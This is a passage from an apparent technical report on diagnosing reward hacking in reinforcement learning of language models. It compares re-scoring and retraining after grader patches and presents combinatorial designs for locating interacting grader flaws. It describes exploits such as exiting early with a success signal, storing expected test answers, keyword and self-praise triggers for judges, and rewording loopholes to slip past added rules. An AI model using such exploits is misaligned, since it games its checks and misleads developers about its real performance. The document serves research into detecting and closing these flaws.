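Unlike re-scoring or editing outputs, retraining lets the policy respond to a change in the grader. The investigator fixes one flaw and trains again from the same starting model, with the same prompts and training settings, as in the closed-pattern runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. This shows what the policy learns when it can't exploit that flaw.

Re-scoring and retraining can seem to contradict each other when the policy learns a replacement exploit. In one invented case, a grader runs programs against a fixed set of tests. A program can pass by exiting early with a success signal (flaw A) or by storing the expected answers (flaw B). After training, 60% of the policy's programs exit early, 30% are correct and 10% fail, so the training score is 0.90.

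Re-scoring these programs with A closed gives 0.30, and re-scoring them with B closed gives 0.90. A therefore accounts for 0.60 of the current outputs' score, and B for none of it. The developers close A and retrain from the same starting point, expecting a large drop, but the new policy scores 0.85. Judging by the training scores alone, A contributed only 0.05.

35% of the new policy's programs are correct and 50% store the answers, so re-scoring them with B also closed lowers the score to 0.35. The first re-scoring was accurate for the old outputs, but it could not show what the policy would learn next. Retraining correctly showed that closing A would barely lower the score, but the score alone could not show that B had replaced A. Retraining is therefore much more useful if the investigator saves the new outputs and re-scores them too.

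### A retraining design for two flaws

To measure how A and B interact during training, the investigator trains under four conditions, closing neither flaw, A only, B only, or both. The natural outcome to compare is the unearned reward, the training score minus the reference score. Here are the results for the invented grader:

| Flaws closed | Training score | Reference score | Unearned reward |
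|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Write $U$ for the unearned reward, with the closed flaws as a subscript. Closing A while B is open changes it by $U_A - U_{\text{neither}} = 0.50 - 0.60 = -0.10$. Closing A while B is closed changes it by $U_{\text{both}} - U_B = 0.00 - 0.60 = -0.60$. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

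$$(U_{\text{both}} - U_B) - (U_A - U_{\text{neither}}) = -0.60 - (-0.10) = -0.50.$$

An interaction of zero would mean that closing A has the same effect whether or not B is open. The large negative value means that each flaw can largely replace the other during training. Closing B alone removes none of the unearned reward, closing A alone removes little of it, and closing both removes all of it.

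Re-scoring the original outputs in the same four ways would give an interaction of exactly zero, because none of those programs stores answers. Two flaws can therefore be redundant for a policy in training without being redundant in any output it has produced. Conversely, if every output contains both triggers, re-scoring can show redundancy between two flaws even though the policy would never have learned one of the exploits by itself.

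The reference score is needed because the policy's honest ability also differs between conditions. The training scores would give $0.55 - 0.90 - 0.85 + 0.90 = -0.30$, which mixes the lost exploits with the rise in correct programs from 30% to 55%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a simpler version of this design. It trains each policy against a grader with only one fault and compares that policy with a control trained on the exact reward, so it can't measure how faults interact.

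### Why one run per condition is not enough

The seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, affects which outputs the policy samples during training. An exploit with a propensity of 0.1% appears about once in every four batches of 256 outputs, and chance determines whether it first appears in a group where it earns a large advantage. Once an exploit is common, it reinforces itself. Runs with identical settings can therefore end with hacking in most outputs or in almost none.

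A single run per condition can easily mislead. If an exploit takes over in 60% of runs whether or not a patch is applied, there is a 24% chance that it takes over only in the unpatched run, which would make the patch look successful, and a 24% chance that it takes over only in the patched run, which would make the patch look harmful. With three runs per condition, the chance that the exploit takes over in all three unpatched runs and none of the patched ones is only 1.4%.

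Interactions need more runs than simple comparisons do, because they combine the uncertainty of four averages. If the unearned reward is 0.60 in half of the runs and zero in the rest, its standard deviation is 0.30. If that holds in every condition, the standard error of the interaction with $n$ runs per condition is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.30^2}{n}} = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With one run per condition this is 0.60, which is larger in magnitude than the interaction of −0.50 in the example. With three runs per condition it is 0.35. Reducing it to about half the size of the interaction takes six runs per condition, or 24 in total. A comparison of only two conditions needs half as many runs in each for the same precision.

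Collecting more outputs from each run does not solve this. Ten thousand outputs from one run give a precise estimate of what that policy does, but no information about how another run would have ended. Using the same seed in every condition also helps little, because the policies diverge as soon as the graders reward different outputs.

It is best to report every run separately. If half of the runs have an unearned reward of 0.60 and half have none, the average of 0.30 describes none of them. In the Countdown experiment by Ward and colleagues, two of the three runs without a penalty collapsed, so someone who had trained only one policy could have reported either outcome as typical. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the policies trained on one of the faulty graders had a lower true reward than the control in every replication. The difference was not always statistically significant, but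 this consistency is more convincing than a large difference in a single replication would have been.

### Patches that reject honest work

Re-scoring and retraining both rely on a patch closing the intended flaw and doing nothing else. Rajan tested this for patches written by a language model, which were new tests for SWE-bench tasks whose existing tests had accepted a wrong solution. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the developers' correct solution. Errors in the tests included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour.

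Another language model judged whether each test would block the exploit it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and only 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 rejected the correct solution and 16 accepted both the correct solution and the exploit. In the clearest comparison, the judge rated 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to rule out relying on a judge's verdict when the patch can be run.

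Rajan therefore counts a patch as working only if it accepts the correct solution and rejects the exploit. The rule is practical at a larger scale. He confirmed 324 wrong solutions in an open coding agent's training data, and his pipeline found a test that met both conditions for 290 of them.

But a single correct solution may not be enough to expose a bad patch. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each repair against one reference solution, which didn't use the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code. Some repairs blocked that function, and the check missed it. The team later had a model relax these restrictions and re-scored the same programs. The table gives the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs that each version accepted:

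| Grader | Published exploits | Its own attacks | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as repaired | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, as repaired | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

After five rounds of repairs, the grader seemed to have almost eliminated the attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution. Some of its restrictions blocked a function that honest programs needed too. Relaxing them readmitted most of the attacks, so much of the apparent success came from blocking that function. By round 8, the other repairs were enough to stop the attacks without those restrictions. An investigator who looked only at the attacks would have thought the as-repaired graders from rounds 5 and 8 nearly equivalent.

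Having a language model attempt each task honestly after every repair catches more of these errors, but not all. Zhong and colleagues did this on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, and the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a logistic regression debugging task, a new test compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test stopped programs that faked convergence, but it also rejected honest solutions that added regularization, a standard technique that changes the gradients.

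Such a patch distorts both kinds of experiment. In re-scoring, the lost credit for honest work looks like credit that came from the flaw. Re-scoring outputs that the reference grader accepts reveals the error, because their scores should not change. In retraining, the patch lowers the acceptance rate of ordinary outputs, which gives any remaining exploit a larger advantage under GRPO. The policy may then turn to flaw B because the patch for A made honest work less rewarding, rather than because A was closed.

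### Patches that close too much or too little

A patch that accidentally closes a second flaw makes the diagnosis misleading. Suppose the patch for A in the invented grader also closes B. The condition labelled "A closed" is then actually "both closed", so its unearned reward is 0.00 instead of 0.50. The interaction becomes $(0.00 - 0.60) - (0.00 - 0.60) = 0$, and A appears to be responsible for all the unearned reward. The investigator can catch this by checking that each patched grader still accepts known exploits of the other flaws.

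Developers often make several changes at once to get training working again quickly. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that a lenient language-model grader contributed to repeated collapses in reward on one set of tasks. The team strengthened the checks on execution, shortened the runs, and ended any run that made a malformed tool call, giving it zero reward. Training then remained stable for 100 steps. This was a sensible repair, but the result can't show which of the changes was necessary.

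Other patches block an exploit only part of the time. Suppose a patch reduces an exploit's false-positive rate from 90% to 10%. By the earlier formula for groups of eight, the exploit's average advantage is then about −0.41 on prompts where the grader accepts 30% of outputs, but +0.21 on prompts where it accepts only 5%. Training can still reinforce the exploit on the hardest prompts. Whether the exploit takes over may depend on a few early successes, so using several seeds matters even more when a patch is imperfect.

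A patch's effect also depends on how training treats the exploits it detects. If they receive zero reward, they lower the exploit's average advantage. If the developers drop them from training, only the undetected exploits affect the policy, and those all receive full reward. A penalty discourages the exploit more strongly than zero reward does, but as the Countdown experiment showed, it can also move the policy to exploits that the detector misses. An investigator should treat these as different interventions rather than assume that each one just closes the flaw.

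Some flaws can't be fixed by changing the grader. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, this leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion, so no check of the final state can distinguish the two.

### Patches that block the wording

A patch can also block one form of an exploit while leaving its mechanism available. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* studies this in 72 simulated environments, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed. The policy writes a plan for doing well under the rules, and a language model simulates the consequences and scores them. After each training step, a language model writes a new rule against each successful exploit. Plans that violate any of these rules receive no reward.

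The paper estimates how many independent patches each loophole would need. A language model described the underlying gap and counted the fewest separate rules that would close it, using real amendments as a guide. On average, the loopholes found through reinforcement learning needed about as many rules as those found by an evolutionary search that left the model's weights unchanged.

The two sets of strategies differed more when tested against a shared list of rules. In each of five rounds, the researchers closed the most common remaining loophole and had the language model judge which strategies still worked. The strategies from reinforcement learning kept working markedly longer, while many from the evolutionary search failed together. Counting patches for each loophole separately can therefore overstate how independent the loopholes are. Both results depend on a language model's judgement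 of the rules, since no policy trained against them in this comparison.

The longer runs mentioned earlier, with 100 training steps, covered five environments:

| Environment | Loopholes found | Rules added | Step with the best score | Pass rate at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
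| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The policies found 219 loopholes in total, despite the 198 added rules. But the rules had an effect, since the pass rate had fallen to zero by the last step in four of the environments. Those final rates are imprecise because the standard setup produces only six plans per step, so a rate of 17% probably represents a single plan.

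These counts don't give the number of distinct flaws, because many rules targeted an exploit's wording, so a reworded version could appear as a new loophole. The airline environment had 65 loopholes but only ten real amendments to compare them with. A single plan can also combine several exploits. One airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments, using tricks such as booking a flight beyond the real destination and carrying only hand luggage to leave early.

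The policy also did not need training to find most of the loopholes. Across the 32 environments based on real regulations, reinforcement learning found strategies matching 61% of the real amendments. The original model matched 54% with the same number of samples and no added rules, but only 43% when given the growing list of rules with its weights fixed. Sampling from the current policy can therefore reveal many potential replacement exploits before retraining.

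The policy in these experiments could read every new rule in its prompt, so each patch changed its instructions as well as its reward. In most training, a patch changes only the reward, and the policy might adapt less directly. In either case, an investigator can test a patch by rewriting a known exploit in several ways without changing its mechanism. If the patched grader rejects the original but accepts the rewrites, the patch has blocked only the original wording.

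### Choosing an experiment

The table gives the smallest experiment that can answer each question about one or two suspected flaws. Longer lists of suspected flaws need designs that test only some of the combinations.

| Question | Smallest sufficient experiment |
|---|---|
| Does the grader give credit for this feature? | Add the feature to poor outputs that lack it, and compare the training and reference scores before and after |
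| Do the present outputs profit from either of two flaws, and do the flaws interact? | Re-score the stored outputs with neither, A, B and both closed |
| Do they profit from a feature when nobody can patch the grader cleanly? | Remove the feature from accepted outputs; if another trigger may be redundant, remove each alone and both together |
| Does a patch close only the intended flaw? | Grade varied correct solutions, reworded versions of the exploit, and exploits of other flaws |
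| What would the policy have learned without flaw A? | Retrain from the start with A open and with A closed, using several seeds for each, and re-score the new outputs |
| What would the current policy learn next if A were closed? | Continue training from the current checkpoint with A closed, using several seeds |
| Can A and B replace each other during training? | Retrain with neither, A, B and both closed, using several seeds for each, and compare the unearned reward |

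## Testing few combinations instead of all of them

An investigator who suspects two flaws has only four combinations to test. With ten flaws, there are 1,024 combinations, and the flaws form 45 pairs and 120 triples, any of which might interact.

Whether 1,024 is too many depends on the experiment. Re-scoring 500 stored outputs under every combination takes 512,000 grader calls, which is affordable for a test suite that finishes in a second but less so for a language-model judge. Retraining takes far more computation. If a small training run takes 4.8 GPU hours and each combination gets three seeds, the total is

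$$1{,}024 \times 3 \times 4.8 \approx 14{,}700 \text{ GPU hours},$$

or about 20 months on a single GPU.

Statisticians and software testers have several methods for testing only some of the combinations. Each relies on an assumption about how the factors combine. If the assumption is false, the conclusion can be wrong even though it fits every measurement.

### Half of the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the combinations. Each flaw is open in half of the selected combinations, and the investigator estimates its effect by comparing their average score with the average of the rest. Every score contributes to the estimate for every flaw, which is useful when scores are noisy.

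The essay judge with four flaws shows how this can fail. Keywords (K) or citations (C) add 0.20 to the score, and using both adds no more. Length (L) and self-praise (P) add another 0.20, but only together. Suppose an investigator tests just the eight settings with an even number of open flaws. The score is 0.50 with none open, 0.70 with any two open and 0.90 with all four open. Four independent flaws worth 0.10 each would give exactly these scores, so the investigator sees no sign of interaction and expects closing K alone to lower the score from 0.90 to 0.80, but it would stay at 0.90.

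The other eight settings expose the error:

| Open flaws | Actual score | Score if the flaws were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Only K, or only C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Only L, or only P | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| K and C, with either L or P | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| L and P, with either K or C | 0.90 | 0.80 |

All eight predictions are off by 0.10, so testing any one setting from this half would have been enough to reject the model. Treating the flaws as independent explains all of the variation in score among the settings the investigator used, but only half of the variation among these eight. A model of how flaws combine should therefore be tested on some settings that weren't used to fit it.

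To see why the even settings hide the interactions, write $x = +1$ for an open flaw and $x = -1$ for a closed one. The sixteen scores then follow the formula

$$v = 0.70 + 0.05\,(x_K + x_C + x_L + x_P) - 0.05\,x_K x_C + 0.05\,x_L x_P.$$

When an even number of flaws is open, the product of all four $x$ values is $+1$, so $x_K x_C$ always equals $x_L x_P$, and the last two terms cancel in every setting. The design can measure only the sum of the two interactions, a limitation statisticians call aliasing, and here that sum is zero. It also cannot separate K–L from C–P, or K–P from C–L.

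With an odd number of open flaws, $x_L x_P$ equals $-x_K x_C$, so the two terms reinforce each other and the interaction shows up in the scores. But the odd settings alone would not show which pairs interact, because a grader in which only K and C interacted, twice as strongly, would give the same eight scores. No set of eight settings could estimate all the effects separately, because the average, four single effects and six pair effects make eleven unknowns.

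The estimate of 0.10 for each flaw is correct as an average over all sixteen settings, but the half-fraction loses the information about which repairs will work.

Larger designs alias fewer effects. For ten flaws, a standard 128-setting design separates all single effects and pairwise interactions from one another if interactions among three or more flaws are negligible. A 32-setting design separates the single effects from the pairwise interactions but mixes some of those interactions with each other. Retraining the policy under all 128 settings, with three seeds each, would still take about 1,800 GPU hours.

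### Testing flaws in groups

If only a few flaws matter, an investigator can test several at once. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed this in 1943 for screening army recruits. Laboratories could pool the recruits' blood samples, and one negative result would clear the whole group. If exactly one of ten flaws is active, an investigator can find it in at most four tests by closing half of the remaining candidates each time. *Disjoint Spread Systems and Fault Location* (Colbourn, Fan and Horsley, 2021) treats the search for one faulty setting in a complex system as a problem of this kind.

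Group testing assumes that a group tests positive whenever it contains an active member, but interacting flaws violate this assumption. An investigator who opens L and P in the fully repaired essay judge, or closes K and C in the original one, gets a positive result for the pair but a negative result for each flaw alone.

Delta debugging, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed to find the change that broke a program, can handle such groups. It searches for a set that still produces the failure but would stop producing it if anything more were removed. If neither half of the current set produces the failure on its own, it tests smaller pieces and also tests the set with one piece left out at a time.

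Suppose the investigator uses the method to find a smaller set of the essay judge's open flaws that still gives a score of 0.90. Neither half of the list is enough. Leaving out K doesn't change the score, because C earns the same credit, but leaving out any other flaw after that lowers it, so the method returns {C, L, P}. These three flaws are enough for the full score, but they are misleading as a list of repairs, because a developer who closed all three would still leave K earning 0.20.

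Delta debugging works better when applied to the repairs, to find which closures bring the score down to 0.50. It then returns {K, C, P}, which removes all the credit. However, it gives only one answer, although {K, C, L} would work equally well, and it doesn't show that K and C are redundant or that L and P depend on each other.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have the same problem with configuration options, since a program with ten on-off options has 1,024 configurations. They often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any $t$ options appears at least once. The number $t$ is called the array's strength.

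*Feedback Driven Adaptive Combinatorial Testing* (Dumlu, 2011) gives an array of strength three for ten on-off options that has only 13 tests. The ten options form 120 triples, each with eight combinations of values, for 960 combinations in all. Each test covers one combination from every triple, which is why 13 tests can cover all 960. Retraining a policy under 13 settings with three seeds each would take about 190 GPU hours.

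A covering array can show that some combination of options causes a failure, but generally not which one. If a single test fails, the cause could be any of the 120 triples in it, or any pair or single option.

### Locating and detecting arrays

A locating array adds enough tests to identify the faulty combination. *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (Konishi, Kojima and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer with two layouts, two paper sizes, colour on or off, and three ways of printing on one or both sides. Of the 24 possible tests, six are enough to cover every pair of values and ten are enough to identify one faulty pair. If only tests 4, 5 and 10 fail, the faulty pair must be A5 paper with colour off, because no other pair appears in exactly those three tests.

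This works only if there is at most one faulty pair. With two, their failures overlap, and the pattern may match the wrong pair or none. A detecting array is safer. If there are no more faulty combinations than the investigator allowed for, every harmless combination appears in at least one test that contains no faulty ones. That test passes, which clears the combination. As Colbourn and colleagues note, the investigator can then find the faulty combinations by listing those that appear only in failed tests. If there are more than expected, some harmless combinations may stay on the list, but according to Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021), a detecting array never clears a faulty one.

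Locating a faulty pair of values takes more tests than covering every pair. For a shopping app with 72 possible combinations of price, address, shipping and payment, Jin and colleagues need 13 tests to cover every pair, 19 to locate one faulty pair and 24 for a detecting array. The difference can be small when each factor has only two values. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) covers every pair of values for four such factors in six tests and locates a faulty pair in seven.

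Testers call a value that is never part of a fault a safe value. Grader flaws often have one, the closed setting, because a closed flaw should not earn any credit. Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues explain in *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that if every factor has a safe value, an ordinary covering array of strength $t + d$ can identify up to $d$ faulty combinations of $t$ factors. One pair of jointly necessary flaws therefore requires strength three, and the 13 tests above are enough to find it among ten flaws.

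Suppose L and P earn credit together, and the investigator also suspects the pair K and L. An array of strength three must include a test with K and L open and P closed. If no other flaw earns credit, that test gives the base score, which rules out K and L as a pair.

The essay judge is harder because K, C and the pair L–P each earn credit separately. To clear another pair on a longer list, a test has to open that pair while keeping K, C and at least one of L and P closed, which requires strength five and many more tests. The shortcut also fails if one of the listed errors lowers the score, since closing that error may then be part of what raises it.

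An array that can locate more than one fault can also be hard to construct. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of 20 factors with three values each, which have 1,710 pairs of values. To build an array that locates two faulty pairs, a program may have to compare about 1.46 million possible explanations, which takes more than a trillion comparisons. For ten flaws that are either open or closed, the same calculation gives about 130 million comparisons, which is manageable.

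Noise is a bigger problem for graders. A judge may change its verdict, or an exploit may fail to spread in one training run by chance, and one wrong result can point to the wrong combination. Dougherty and colleagues therefore build arrays in which every combination appears several times and any two explanations differ in several tests. All the tests are fixed in advance, which suits training runs that must run in parallel. Re-scoring is quick enough that each test can instead be chosen after the earlier results are in, based on how much information it should add.

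### How many factors real faults involve

An array of strength three is adequate only if the important interactions involve no more than three flaws. There seems to be no survey of how many flaws typically interact in graders, but software testers have studied the same question in software for many years.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors trigger most software failures, and that progressively fewer require three or more. NIST (2016) knew of no failure that involved more than six factors. An earlier summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, puts the maximum at between four and six, but calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

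Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) obtained much less favourable results in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*. They cite an earlier study in which single parameters accounted for 67% of failures, combinations of up to two for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. They tested 37 train-control programs written by engineers at Bombardier Transportation in Sweden. They made 1,368 faulty versions, each with one small change, such as a different logical operation or a negated input.

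| Strength of the test suite | Average number of tests | Average share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 52% |
| 3 | 51 | 57% |
| 4 | 106 | 61% |

The differences in the share of faults found were not statistically significant, and the share ranged from 0% to 100% for individual programs. Ahmed and colleagues had expected over 90%. They suggest that faults may involve more factors than testers had thought.

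That is possible, but the study's results don't rule out other explanations. The programs depend on timing and continuous inputs, but the tests used only selected values, so a suite could cover every combination of those values and still miss a fault. Some of the changes may also have had no effect on a program's behaviour, and the study counted any such changes as missed faults. The study is good evidence that covering all combinations of four inputs can leave many faults undiscovered, but weak evidence about how many inputs each fault involved.

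Missing values are less of a problem for a list of grader flaws, because each flaw is either open or closed. Interactions among many flaws may be more of a problem, because a pass mark can mean that an output passes only when many unrelated flaws are open together. For example, if an output deserves 0.60, the pass mark is 0.80, and each of five flaws adds 0.04, the output passes only when all five are open. If the grader stores the underlying score, that score would show five independent effects.

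### Failures that leave combinations untested

Covering arrays also assume that a test exercises every combination it contains. Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing*, argue that this is often false. If a program crashes early because of one option, the test never reaches the code that depends on the others. Developers may then believe they have tested combinations that never ran.

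Dumlu illustrates this with four options and eight tests, the same even half-fraction that misled the investigator of the essay judge. The eight tests cover every combination of any three options. Suppose the program fails whenever the first option is on. Then four of the tests fail, and each contains a combination of the other three options that no other test includes. Half of the combinations of those three options may therefore remain untested. In this case, the tester can switch the first option off and run the four tests again.

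The cause of a failure is harder to see when there are more options. Yılmaz and colleagues developed a method that runs the tests, infers which options probably caused the failures, and generates new tests that cover the masked combinations while avoiding those causes. It repeats this until each combination has either been properly tested or been found to cause a failure itself. They tried it on two widely used open-source systems and found that masking occurs in practice. In MySQL, a database system and one of the two studied in Dumlu's thesis, about 250 of roughly 1,000 test cases could not run under certain configurations.

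A patch that rejects everything is the grader equivalent of a crash. If the patch for one flaw contains a wrong import path and fails every program, all settings with that flaw closed score zero, and half of the design provides no information about the other flaws. A training run that collapses also leaves its setting untested.

A flaw that works well can cause as much masking as a broken patch. Suppose a grader can only pass or fail an output, and three of its ten flaws are each enough to pass every stored output. At least one of the three is open in 896 of the 1,024 combinations, and in those everything passes whatever the other seven flaws do. An investigator can learn about those seven only from the remaining 128 combinations, so a set of 13 settings chosen in advance may include only one or two informative ones. The remedy is to keep the three known flaws closed in the next round and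 design a new set of tests for the other seven.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

The formula for the essay judge's scores in terms of $x$ is a Fourier transform for on-off factors. With four flaws it could have sixteen terms, but only seven are non-zero. Sparse Fourier methods assume that a few large terms typically account for nearly all of the variation, and they search for those terms without testing every combination of flaws.

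*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method to explain the outputs of language models. The factors are parts of one input, such as its words or sentences. SPEX masks many selections of these parts and records how the model's output changes.

SPEX deliberately chooses the selections so that many terms are aliased. If only a few terms are large, most of the resulting sums contain at most one of them. SPEX then repeats the measurements after switching certain factors between masked and unmasked, which reverses the sign of some terms and not others. It uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes to identify the large term in each sum from the pattern of reversals. SPEX then subtracts each identified term from the other sums in which it appears, which often leaves another large term on its own.

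SPEX handles about 1,000 features, while earlier methods that measured interactions stopped at around 20. It predicted a model's output under new masks up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each feature separately. In one example, a question-answering model received 128 sentences, three of which people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX identified those three as the most important three-way interaction. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when there is no small set of large terms.

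SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many by fitting decision trees to the measurements and extracting the interactions from the trees. The method requires the interactions to be hierarchical, meaning a large term for several features comes with large terms for smaller sets of the same features. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from a large interaction gave another large term more than 80% of the time.

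The essay judge meets this condition. L and P each earn nothing when all the other flaws are closed, but each has an average effect of 0.10 over all settings, which the trees can detect. Two flaws that earned credit only when exactly one of them was open would have no average effect, and ProxySPEX might miss them. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do worse on such interactions.

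Neither method helps with a list of ten flaws. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, SPEX would need several thousand evaluations, more than the 1,024 possible combinations. These methods are more promising for finding triggers that nobody has listed. An investigator could mask different sentences of a long essay, have the judge score each version and look for sentences that raise the score together. The papers do not include tests of this on graders, and a judge may score an essay full of gaps oddly, so the investigator would have to use natural edits to confirm any trigger found this way.

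These methods also suit re-scoring better than retraining. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to an image classifier's training examples. Each measurement required training a new classifier, which they describe as very compute-intensive. SPEX uses 20,000 evaluations for 100 features, and even a tenth of that would mean 2,000 training runs.

### Re-score widely, then retrain selectively

Re-scoring takes much less computation than retraining, so it makes sense to use it for the wide search and retrain only for the few interactions it finds. The investigator first checks the patches on honest solutions and on exploits of other flaws, then collects outputs from several checkpoints.

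If the grader is a quick program, the investigator can re-score these outputs under all 1,024 combinations and doesn't need to assume anything about the size of the interactions.

For a slower grader, one could test 57 settings: everything closed, each flaw open alone, each pair open alone, and the original grader with everything open. This gives the interaction term for every pair. Adding all the single and pair terms to the base score should reproduce the original score, and if it doesn't, some interaction involves three or more flaws. For the essay judge, the sum is

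$$0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 - 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90,$$

which matches.

This check is reliable only if the scores contain almost no noise. With ten flaws, the sum uses the base score 36 times and each single-flaw score eight times, so an independent error of about 0.01 in every score produces an error of about 0.45 in the predicted total, which makes it useless. Kang and colleagues avoid calculating directly with these interaction terms because they amplify noise. For a language-model judge, the balanced design with 128 settings is better because it estimates each effect from all the scores. A few further settings can then test its predictions.

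Suppose this leaves two interacting pairs, such as K–C and L–P. Because no term connects them, the investigator can study each pair separately during retraining. That takes seven conditions: the original grader, each of the four flaws closed alone, and each pair closed together. An eighth condition, with all ten flaws closed, shows whether any unearned reward remains that the listed flaws don't account for. With six seeds per condition, the 48 runs take about 230 GPU hours, less than 2% of the time needed to test every combination with only three seeds.

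Re-scoring can't show which flaws the policy would turn to next, so the investigator should also test any flaw whose trigger the starting policy already produces and the grader often accepts, even if re-scoring found no effect. If re-scoring the retrained policies' outputs shows a new exploit, the next round of retraining should close the flaw behind it in one run, and both that flaw and the one it replaced in another.

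## Evidence from inside the policy and the grader

Re-scoring, editing and retraining examine only the inputs and outputs of the policy and the grader, which is sometimes not enough. Suppose the answer to a maths problem has leaked into the prompt, disguised as a problem number. A policy that copies the answer and a policy that solves the problem may write the same text, so no change to the grader can separate them. The difference still matters because only the policy that solves the problem will keep succeeding when the leak is gone.

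Graders present a similar problem when two triggers always occur together. Someone with access to the grader's weights can try to find out which trigger it responds to without writing an unnatural essay that contains only one of them.

### Splitting a reward model's score

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing its last step, which would choose the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. It then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

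$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

The hidden state is itself a sum. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. Each part adds its own contribution $c_k$ to the initial state $h_0$, so the score splits exactly into

$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_k w \cdot c_k + b.$$

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for this calculation and applies it to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In both, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 response pairs, which suggests that it matters most.

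Nadaf then used activation patching to test whether the split shows what the score depends on. While the reward model processed the better response in a pair, he replaced one part's output with its output for the worse response and measured the change in score. The parts that contributed most did not have the largest effects when patched. Over the 64 parts, the mean rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In one Skywork example, the last MLP contributed 5.60 to the score but had almost no effect when patched, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31.

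Nadaf thinks redundant pathways may be responsible, with some parts of the grader compensating for a change in another. That would be the same problem as with flaws K and C, but inside the grader. But redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step follows it, so no later part could compensate. The last MLP may add about the same amount to both responses' scores, in which case swapping its outputs would change little.

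The large effect of the first MLP is also hard to interpret. It is almost five times the average score gap between the better and worse responses in the helpfulness set (6.4), so the swap may have put the network into a state that no real response would produce. The correlations are a good reason not to treat the split as causal evidence, but they are based on only three pairs per model, which is too few for a good estimate of how misleading the split usually is.

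Even a split that predicted the effect of every intervention would identify parts of a network rather than flaws. To find flaws, the software looks for directions in the hidden state that correspond to qualities of the text. In Skywork, moving the hidden state along the direction for confidence raised the reward, but the direction for hedging raised it nearly as much. Since these qualities are opposites, the two directions probably have something else in common. When Nadaf changed the text instead, Skywork scored the confident versions lower, although he tried only two pairs. An investigator should therefore test a direction's label by editing real responses.

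### Bias directions in language-model judges

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, estimated such directions more carefully for seven biases in three open-weight judges. They took many answers and added to each a cue unrelated to its quality, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. They then found the direction for each bias by comparing the judge's hidden states with and without the cue.

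They then changed the hidden state without changing the text. When they added a bias's direction to the hidden state for an answer without the cue, the judge scored the answer much as if the cue were there. When they subtracted the direction for an answer with the cue, the score returned to near its normal level. A random direction of the same length had far less effect.

This could patch a judge whose code nobody can repair. If every essay in a log is long and repeats keywords, an investigator could subtract the direction for length, the direction for keywords, both or neither, and compare the four scores.

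However, the method only partly distinguishes between biases. When Xu and colleagues substituted the direction for a different bias, the effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the right direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. Subtracting the direction for length might therefore also remove some of the credit for keywords, so it needs the same check as any other patch that might also fix a second flaw.

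These biases also differ from the ones a policy would exploit. The experiments on hidden states used three kinds of cue that lower the score, whereas a policy learns triggers that raise it. Of the favourable cues tried on Llama 3.1 8B, only a claim that the answer had been carefully revised clearly raised scores. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered scores on all nine sets of questions.

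### Editing the final weights

A reward model allows a simpler patch, because its last step is just a weighted sum. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the weights $w$. For an attribute such as length, they find the direction $C$ in which the hidden state tends to move as the attribute increases, and reduce the weights' dependence on it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

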